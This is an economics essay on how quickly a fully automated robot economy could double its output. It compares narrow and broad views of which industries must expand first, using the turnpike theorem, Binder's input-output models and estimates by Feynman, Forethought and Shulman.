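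Albert Hirschman objected in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958) that a country able to start all these industries at once would hardly be poor. He thought poor countries lacked the ability to make investment decisions more than they lacked money. He therefore argued that a government should push a few industries with strong links to others. A steelworks, for example, gives investors a reason to open coal mines and to make steel tools. Shortages and high profits then show investors where to build next. Hirschman saw some merit even in letting factories run short of power, because their owners would press the government to supply it. A power station built ahead of demand might stand idle.

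He agreed that every sector grows over a few decades, but along the way some sectors run ahead and others catch up. Growth may look balanced if we only compare the economy at two dates years apart.

Rosenstein-Rodan's main argument depends on workers spending their wages. Robots earn no wages and buy no consumer goods, so the argument gives no reason to expand consumer industries along with the rest. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised a related doubt, asking who would buy all the output if people control the economy and want only a limited number of cars. Others replied that owners could keep building factories for their own purposes, such as an arms race. That shows growth doesn't require consumers, though owners would still need a reason to continue it.

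The argument about suppliers carries over better. Nobody will build a plant for gear-cutting machines without expecting somebody else to build gear plants.

Rosenstein-Rodan's plan was also less balanced than its reputation suggests. He wanted the region to build light industry and import its machinery, because heavy industry elsewhere had spare capacity and building more would be wasteful. Supporters of the narrow view make much the same argument about a young robot economy. One region can import its machinery for a long time, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import it from.

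### The turnpike theorem

In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow studied a version of the problem that has an exact answer. They asked how an economy should invest to have as much as possible of certain goods at some distant date. Their result, which Lionel McKenzie and others later generalized, is called the turnpike theorem, after American toll motorways. On a long journey it is faster to drive to the motorway, even if it is out of the way, and leave it only near the destination. Similarly, the economy should move to von Neumann's fastest-growing mix of industries and shift towards the goods it needs only near the end.

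The toy economy of machines and energy illustrates the theorem. In its best mix, 60 of every 100 machines make machines, 40 make energy, and the economy grows at 0.6 a year. Suppose instead that it starts with 10 machines making machines and 90 making energy, and nobody can move a machine after installing it. It then has far more energy than it can use but makes only 10 machines a year.

If the owners expand both industries at the same rate from the start, nine of every ten new machines go to the energy industry. The economy grows at only 0.1 a year, so energy capacity takes 6.9 years to double.

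If every new machine goes to the machine industry, that industry grows at 1.0 a year. After 2.6 years it has 135 machines, the right number to go with the 90 in the energy industry, and both industries can then grow at 0.6 a year. Energy capacity doesn't grow until then. It doubles 3.8 years after the start and doubles again 1.2 years later.

Even if the only goal is more energy, expanding the machine industry first is fastest. Sending every new machine to the energy industry from the start would add ten machines a year, so doubling energy capacity would take nine years. The quickest plan is to expand the machine industry for 2.2 years and then send all its output to the energy industry for one year, which takes 3.2 years in total.

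Suppose the owners want as much energy capacity as possible after 20 years. The best plan is to build up only the machine industry for 2.6 years, keep to the 60:40 mix for 16.4 years, and send all new machines to the energy industry in the last year. With a horizon of 40 years, the middle stage lasts 20 years longer and the other two stay the same. If the owners wanted machines instead of energy, the plan would change only in the final year.

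The same reasoning applies to an economy with hundreds of goods. Any mix other than the fastest-growing one loses some growth every year, and the losses compound. Moving to the fastest-growing mix and later away from it causes only a one-time loss, so the move is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. Over a short horizon it may not be, and an owner who wanted as many robots as possible within two years might never go near that mix.

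### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

Binder's transition model applies this theorem to the United States, using official tables grouped into 71 industries. In the model, robots and computers can do all the work from the first day. At every moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build.

No industry can produce more than its installed capacity allows, though the planner may leave plants idle. The planner must first use each industry's output to supply the other industries, replace worn-out equipment and keep household consumption at today's level. Only what remains can go into new plants. Existing trade with other countries continues, but all growth must come from domestic production. The planner aims to end the period with the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing mix. By the turnpike theorem, almost any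 other distant goal would lead to the same growth path.

Machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, mainly electricity, are the last to double. The table gives the time from the start until utilities reach each multiple of their present output.

| Utilities output | Present running hours | Emergency running hours |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the present level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
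| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes only 1.9 years at present hours, or 1.4 at emergency hours, and the third takes 1.5 or 1.1. An economy that had the best mix of industries from the start would need 1.3 or 1.0 years for each doubling. Starting with today's mix therefore adds about four years at present hours, or two at emergency hours, to the first three doublings combined, and very little after that.

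This order follows from how big each industry is now and how much equipment it needs. Machinery is only about 1 per cent of US output, so a modest amount of investment can double it. Electricity generation is already large, and each new power station takes a lot of equipment. A planner who began with power stations would have to rely on today's small machinery and electrical plants to make all the turbines and transformers.

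Robots themselves hardly affect the timing. If robots and computers cost nothing at all, utilities would double in 4.1 years instead of 4.3.

Binder also tried making household consumption grow from the first day, with every consumer good rising in proportion. The model then had no solution, so growing everything together from the start was impossible in it as well as slow. Several industries already send their whole surplus to households and have nothing left to expand with. Consumption could grow only if the planner first had a year to build capacity.

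### Building delays and saving

In the basic model, new plants start work at once. If every new plant and machine has to wait half a year, the first doubling of utilities at emergency hours takes 4.1 years instead of 2.4. The delay adds 1.7 years because the waits follow one another. For example, a power station needs turbines from a new machinery plant, which first needed machine tools from another new plant. The model also starts with nothing under construction, unlike a real economy, so no new capacity arrives in the first six months.

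The planner in those calculations invests everything that households don't already consume. In another version, Binder limits investment to a fixed share of output, so consumption rises as the economy grows. The table shows results at emergency running hours.

| Maximum share of output invested | Building delay | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
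| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years |

Saving half with a half-year delay fits the rounded figures Binder gave in August 2026, which were about four years for the first doubling of electricity and another two for the second.

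Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up the first doubling. Above that rate, the limit is how much machinery, metal and construction the existing plants can turn out, and households can't raise that limit by giving up restaurant meals. Low saving delays the doubling, but less than one might expect. Even if households took 80 per cent of output, close to their present share, and new plants started at once, utilities would double in under six years.

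The realistic delay is hard to judge. Builders use up materials gradually, so *Part 1* counts the average wait as about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. That would mean a delay of six months to a year, and the first doubling would take 4.3 to 5.8 years if half of output were invested. Robots might shorten the delay by working through the night.

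### Starting with a small robot sector

Binder's simpler model of a robot sector that investors seed with a fixed share of GDP each year comes down to one equation. Let *K* be the sector's capital, *g* its growth rate, *Y* the GDP of the existing economy, which stays constant, and *f* the share diverted. Then

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*, which gives *K* = (*fY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the robot sector produces as much as the existing economy. If it takes *k* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when *K* = *kY*, at

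*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*f*) / *g*.

With a growth rate of 0.6 and three dollars of capital per dollar of output, the answer is 4.5 years if investors divert 13 per cent of GDP and 12.5 years if they divert 0.1 per cent. Both are close to Binder's results.

The share *f* matters so little because it appears only inside the logarithm. When *f* is small, halving it delays the result by one doubling time, and going from 13 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes only seven halvings. The growth rate matters much more. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the sector that started with 0.1 per cent of GDP would need 22.7 years.

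This model assumes that the existing economy can supply the right goods, which is doubtful for a large share of GDP. By a rough calculation, 13 per cent of GDP, with the same mix of goods as the fastest-growing economy, would include about as much machinery as the United States now makes. A share of 0.1 per cent would include about 1 per cent of that amount, which investors could easily buy.

A small robot sector can therefore grow for years without anyone rebuilding the rest of the economy, as supporters of the narrow view imagine it would at the start. But in the model, the sector also has the best mix of inputs and the highest growth rate from its first day. A sector that small couldn't run an efficient plant of every kind, so it would have to trade for chips and many other goods, at prices the model leaves out.

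### How far can the transition model be trusted?

The model's planner knows what every industry will need for years ahead. Some evidence suggests that input-output tables can support such planning. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who had developed the method, used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy of 1950 still made most of the same things in similar proportions, and a sixteenfold rise in machinery's share of output is much harder to forecast.

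Private investors also have to guess what other investors will do. Rosenstein-Rodan argued that experience is a poor guide when a region's whole economic structure is changing, so investors overestimate the risk and build too little. Binder's planner is in effect Rosenstein-Rodan's trust with perfect information. AI systems might forecast better than people, but competing owners would still have reasons to hide their plans. Without a planner, the first doubling would probably take longer than the table shows.

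Automation also wouldn't arrive everywhere at once, which Binder points out could make the dates earlier or later. Investors might hesitate at first, and early robot builders would still be learning, which would add time. But by the time robots could do all physical work, the economy might already have moved a good way towards automation and capital goods, which would shorten the transition. Binder leaves both effects out because nobody knows how fast AI will spread.

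Binder checks the number of robots against outside evidence. At emergency hours, the number passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's fast case of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. This is reassuring about the number of robots, but the fast case already assumes a large expansion of reducer production, which the model can't show because its 71 industries are too broad.

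The delay is the same for every industry in this model, although power stations and mines usually take longer to build than machine shops. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives each industry its own delay but assumes that AI eliminates all the time spent on permits and other regulation. That assumption matters most for power stations and transmission lines, which often wait years for approval, so electricity could well lag further behind than in either model.

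All the transition results are for the United States. A reader of *Part 1* asked about China, and Binder answered that reliable Chinese data weren't available but that long-run growth there would probably be somewhat faster, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment. The transition should also be shorter in a country that already makes a lot of machinery and steel. The United States could shorten its own transition by importing more machine tools, but the model doesn't allow trade to rise above today's level.

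A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair description of the transition model, which gives the fastest route open to a planner who wants growth above almost everything else, whereas a real economy would have many owners who want different things.

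### Early and late

The narrow view is right that most inputs can wait in the first few years of the transition. Consumer goods needn't grow at all, and electricity can grow much more slowly than machinery. But investing only in whichever input is slowest to expand would be a mistake, because electricity is the slowest of the important inputs, and the quickest way to get much more of it is to expand machinery first. The industries that have to grow first are machinery, metals and construction, a considerably broader group than the few scarce robot parts in the usual version of the narrow view.

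Supporters of the broad view are wrong if they want every industry to keep its present share during this period. In the toy economy, energy capacity took 6.9 years to double under that policy, compared with 3.2 under the quickest plan. They have a better case for starting to build early. Hirschman's method of waiting for a shortage suits an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, but in one that doubles about once a year, builders have to start well before the shortage appears.

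By about the third doubling, which comes five to eight years after the start in Binder's model, the machinery industry has caught up, and the broad view is close to right for everything in the core. A planner who kept favouring machinery would end up with more machines than there was power to run. A single robot company or a small country might take much longer to reach that stage, because it could keep buying from others.

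## How does the answer change the estimated doubling time?

Estimates of a fully automated economy's doubling time range from about five weeks to more than two years. The shortest estimates cover only a robot or a workshop and assume that its owner can buy everything else, while the longest cover every industry that supplies another. But part of the gap comes from assumptions about technology, running hours and saving, which have little to do with which inputs must grow.

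### A robot or a workshop

The narrowest calculation is the six-week payback of a $30,000 robot, which assumes that wages stay at $30 an hour. If competition from robots cut wages to $3 an hour, the robot would take nearly fourteen months to pay for itself. Binder uses the six-week figure to show that robot labour would be cheap, and estimates the doubling time a different way.

Feynman's five weeks is a real copying time, for the miniature machine shop in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*. He starts from the price of ordinary machine tools, subtracts the steel and treats the rest as labour. On that basis, a machinist would need about a year to build a second machine shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Tools a fifth of the normal size work five times as fast, and robots that never rest gain another factor of four. Feynman then doubles the time because robots are clumsy:

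1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

With full-size tools, the same calculation gives a doubling time of six months. Much of the speed therefore comes from using small machines, which is a choice of technology.

The estimate also leaves out the production of steel, electronics and power, which come from outside. Each machine shop draws 3 kilowatts, so the billion shops Feynman imagines after three years would draw 3 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the world now generates.

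### Adding the factories

Forethought begins with a robot that costs $100,000 and does manual work for which people earn $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it produces $240,000 a year and earns back its price in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the owner expects to spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the whole cost has to be spread over that year's robots, and the factory cost per robot rises tenfold.

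Suppose a share *c* of the robot's present price pays for factories and equipment that last ten years. If robots have to cover all costs within one doubling time of *T* years, then

240,000*T* = 100,000 × (1 − *c* + 10*c*/*T*).

The doubling time *T* is about 0.9 years if *c*, the share of the price that pays for factories and equipment, is 10 per cent. It is 1.3 years if *c* is 30 per cent and 2.0 years if *c* is 100 per cent. Forethought doesn't specify the share, but its estimate of one to two years falls within this range.

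It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less by assuming that half the cost of a robot is human thinking that AI could do cheaply. Halving the doubling time for this reason is too generous, because faster doubling leaves less time to recover the cost of the factories, which cancels part of the saving. With *c* at 30 per cent, halving every cost, including that of building factories, shortens *T* from 1.3 years to 0.9.

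Forethought puts more trust in a broader method, which compares the value of US manufacturers' equipment and buildings with their yearly value added (the value of what they make, minus the inputs they buy). The capital is worth about twice the yearly value added, so manufacturers could reproduce it in about two years. This estimate leaves out labour costs, but Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh them. It also expects much better management by AI to cut the time by a factor of two to four, again to a year or less.

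This method covers factories that make machines for other factories, but not the mines and power stations that supply them. Leaving those out affects the estimate because power stations need far more capital per dollar of value added than manufacturers do. Forethought calls all of this rough. Its main text suggests a doubling time of around a year, while its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years".

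It also gives a reason why the full cost of factories might matter less at first. Owners would convert existing plants to robot production before building new ones, which better technology might have made cheaper by then. The narrow view also relies on starting from existing capacity.

### Shulman's estimate

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI, reasons similarly but is more optimistic about technology. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a $50,000 robot might do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year and so pay for itself within months. But he warned that financial and physical returns would diverge. Doubling the whole industrial system in one year could raise capital costs about tenfold, because a factory would no longer have ten years to pay for itself.

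Shulman thinks cost savings would offset this. Mass production would make robots cheaper, AI would replace expensive human expertise, and engineers would improve the designs. He concludes that the number of robots could double in less than a year at first, and later within months.

The estimate depends on those savings. If a robot cost ten times as much, or $500,000, and did $300,000 of work a year, it would pay for itself in twenty months, which is within Forethought's range before cheap AI labour.

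Carl Shulman makes similar calculations for chips and energy in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. A $30,000 AI chip that did the work of a professional paid $100 an hour would earn back its price in 300 hours. But in 2022 the chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment and only about $70 billion of revenue. To recover the cost of new plants within a year, it would have to charge far more for each chip.

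Solar panels in the best locations return the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. Counting the energy needed to build new panel factories lengthens that time, but Shulman expects technical progress to cut the doubling time for energy to about one month.

These calculations include the factories behind each product but treat each product separately. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complicated organisms double more slowly than simple ones, so an economy with thousands of kinds of product might take years to double. Shulman accepted that the trend is real but attributed much of it to the time animals spend finding food and learning. With unlimited feed, farm chickens grow very large in six weeks, although they rely on people to grow the feed, run the mill and build the barn.

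### Counting every industry

Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers all the industries in the US input-output tables. The table shows how the doubling time, in years, lengthens as the calculation includes more costs. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Present running hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
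| All industries, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier raw materials and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Building delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

At emergency hours, the economy grows at 0.59 a year if its owners reinvest everything. This assumes that mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital as today, and that the average wait is one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

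The allowance for energy is probably too small. Doubling the capital in mining and fuel extraction lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 a year, while an all-solar grid would lower it to 0.45. If delays then cut growth by the same proportion as in the table, the solar economy would double in about 1.8 years. This agrees with Binder's later statement that an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one.

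To allow for consumption, Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The share of output the planner reinvests depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under economists' usual estimates, that share is between half and nearly all. Binder's illustration has the planner reinvest a little over half, which lowers growth to 0.32 a year.

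Competition might raise the reinvested share. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second.

Binder's doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output seems to leave out delays and costlier materials. Growth at half of 0.59 per year would give a doubling time of 28 months.

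The price of robots matters much less in the calculation for all industries than in the narrow calculations. If a robot cost ten times as much, its payback time would rise from six weeks to fourteen months. But making both robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time for all industries at emergency hours from ten and a half months to eighteen, excluding delays. Binder later wrote that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. That understates the effect, although the doubling time rises far less than tenfold.

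The estimate also depends less on the choice of country. With free labour and current running hours, the doubling time ranges from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder considers unreliable.

The next table arranges the estimates by how much the robot economy has to build. The times for single robots are payback times.

| Estimate | What the robot economy has to build | Time |
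|---|---|---|
| Binder, one robot | Nothing beyond what the robot's price pays for | 6 weeks |
| Feynman | Small machine tools and robot arms | 5 weeks |
| Forethought, one robot | Nothing beyond what the robot's price pays for | 5 months |
| Forethought, with new factories | Robots and their factories | 1–2 years |
| Forethought, with cheap AI labour | Robots and their factories | About 1 year |
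| Shulman | Robots and their factories, at much lower cost | Under 1 year, later months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Every industry in the supply chain | 1.2 years |
| The same, with consumption | Every industry in the supply chain, and consumer goods | 2.2 years |

Estimates that cover more tend to give longer doubling times, but not consistently. Forethought's estimate is close to Binder's even though it covers much less, because Forethought makes cautious assumptions about the cost of factories and Binder assumes that plants run around the clock.

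### The same model with fewer industries

A better way to isolate the effect is to vary only the number of industries that limit growth. Binder's payback times for single industries make this possible. The figures below assume full automation, emergency running hours and no consumption, and they leave out delays.

| What limits growth | Maximum yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 35.8 | 7 days |
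| Steel only | 20.1 | 13 days |
| Machine tools only | 12.6 | 20 days |
| Everything except energy | About 1.5 | 5.5 months |
| Everything, with present technology | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Everything, with solar power | 0.48 | 17 months |

If only machine tools limited growth, the economy could double every 20 days, because the machine tool industry needs so little of its own output to expand. Counting every industry makes the doubling time eleven times as long. The robots and factories are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the economy has to build.

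The figure for machine tools stays at 20 days in the solar version, although the whole economy takes ten months longer to double. Somebody who studied only machine tools would therefore miss the slowdown caused by switching to solar power.

Leaving out a single input, even energy, changes the estimated doubling time much less than leaving out nearly all of them. A calculation can therefore omit many ordinary inputs and still come close to the right answer, provided it includes the ones that take the most equipment to expand.

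### Technology, running hours and saving

When Binder allowed firms to change their recipes, the doubling time fell to between four and eight months, from an earlier estimate of roughly a year, even though the calculation still included every industry. The reduction came from better management and from recipes that suit a fast-growing robot economy.

The estimate of four to eight months includes delays, which Binder assumes AI would shorten. It doesn't account for consumption or use a new estimate of resource costs. If the owners reinvested only half of output, the doubling time would be about eight to seventeen months.

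In Binder's estimate with delays and full reinvestment, running factories every hour of the week instead of their present hours cuts the doubling time by about half, from 1.5 years to 0.7. Comparing a robot factory that never closes with an ordinary factory that runs one or two shifts is therefore a poor way to tell which inputs have to grow.

New technology could make a much bigger difference. Binder worked out a design for solar panels made of thin plastic film that would last only a year, with batteries and power lines reaching 1,000 kilometres. The system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. If nothing else limited growth, it could double in about a week. Including the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles used to produce it raises the doubling time to 13 days, and delays raise it to 16.

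The doubling time more than doubles when the calculation includes more of the supply chain, even for a technology far better than today's. The design needs a type of layered solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The calculation also covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, might grow more slowly.

### How much time does spare supply save?

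The toy economy of machines and energy grows at 1.0 a year when it gets free energy from outside, and at 0.6 a year when it has to build its own energy industry.

Suppose the owners start with 100 machines, all making machines, and use 20 units of energy a year. Outside suppliers can provide up to 600 units a year, enough for thirtyfold growth. The economy grows at 1.0 a year until it makes 3,000 machines a year, which takes

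ln(30) / 1.0 = 3.4 years.

From then on, the owners keep using the 600 units but have to produce any further energy themselves. They send 40 of every 100 new machines to the energy industry, and machine output grows at 0.6 a year. Reaching a thousand times the original output takes another

ln(1,000/30) / 0.6 = 5.8 years,

or 9.2 years in total. The table compares this with an unlimited outside supply and with no outside supply at all. Growth is in yearly machine output, and all three economies start at the same level.

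| Outside energy | Time to grow tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| Enough for thirtyfold growth | 2.3 years | 9.2 years | 20.8 years |
| None | 3.8 years | 11.5 years | 23.0 years |

Over the first tenfold increase, an economy with a limited supply of outside energy grows as fast as one with an unlimited supply, as the narrow view would predict. After the limited supply runs out, the economy stays 2.3 years ahead of one with no outside energy, however large they get, but falls further and further behind the one with an unlimited supply.

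For a headroom of *H*, the head start is

ln(*H*) × (1/0.6 − 1/1.0).

In this example, spare capacity gives the economy a fixed head start but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Each doubling of that capacity adds less than six months to the head start. Even enough outside energy for thousandfold growth would put the economy only 4.6 years ahead.

The result assumes, among other things, that outside energy is free. If suppliers charged two machines per unit of energy, the same as the economy's own cost of making it, the owners would have to give up 40 of every 100 machines they made. The economy would grow at 0.6 a year from the start and gain nothing from buying energy. At a price of one machine per unit, it would grow at 0.8 a year and get a head start of about 1.4 years.

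One reason to expect low prices at first is that the owners of today's power stations accept returns of a few per cent a year. By contrast, a robot economy that invests in its own power stations gives up growth of 60 per cent a year on every machine it uses for them. Spare supply is therefore most valuable before competing buyers drive up its price.

The calculation also assumes that the outside supply stays constant. If it grew, but more slowly than 0.6 a year, the head start would last longer but still end. If it grew faster than that, the robot economy could grow faster too, even in the long run. If it shrank, as oil production would once the cheap reserves were gone, the owners would have to replace the lost supply as well as add more, and would lose some or all of the head start.

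Another assumption is that the owners can start producing energy as soon as they need it. If a power station took a year to build and they began building only once energy ran short, output would stay at 3,000 machines a year until the first station opened.

The economy also has to be able to make the missing input. If people still had to do one task in twenty, growth would stop when the economy reached twenty times its starting size, much as it did with the human inspectors at power stations. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, reaching that limit would take about five years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

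Finally, recipes stay the same in the toy economy, but in reality an early lead might bring better technology sooner. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings of a year each, the next three would take eighteen months in total. A head start could then speed up growth for a while as well as bring the date forward. Forethought adds that factories or power stations could hold the whole system back if they improved more slowly than robots, so the gain would again depend on the slower parts of the supply chain.

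### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

Delays shrink the gap between the narrow and broad estimates. As in the toy economy, if everything has to wait τ years before it starts work, growth falls from *a* to the rate *g* that satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*g*τ).

The term e^(−*g*τ) is the size of the economy τ years ago as a fraction of its present size. The faster the economy grows, the smaller this fraction is.

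The table applies the formula to three of Binder's results, with a wait of half a year.

| What limits growth | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools only | 20 days | 2.9 months |
| Everything, with present technology | 7.2 months | 10.7 months |
| Everything, with solar power | 17 months | 21 months |

The delay adds between two and four months to the doubling time in each case. This makes little difference to the solar economy, but it more than quadruples the doubling time for machine tools. At that speed, the economy was less than a quarter of its present size when it ordered the equipment now starting work. Growth limited only by machine tools was eleven times as fast as growth with every industry included, and the delay reduces this to less than four times.

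A single formula for the whole economy comes close to Binder's full calculation. A half-year wait for both buildings and equipment lowers growth from 0.79 a year to 0.59 by the formula and 0.58 in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A three-month wait lowers it to 0.67 and 0.66, respectively.

Better machines also help less when delays are long compared with the doubling time. With a half-year wait, making equipment twice as productive raises growth by about 73 per cent in the solar economy but by only 30 per cent in the machine-tool case. To double every five weeks despite that wait, an economy would need equipment that could reproduce itself in about a day and a half. Anyone who forecasts doubling within weeks therefore has to explain how new mines, factories and power stations could start work within days or weeks, and where their inputs would come from.
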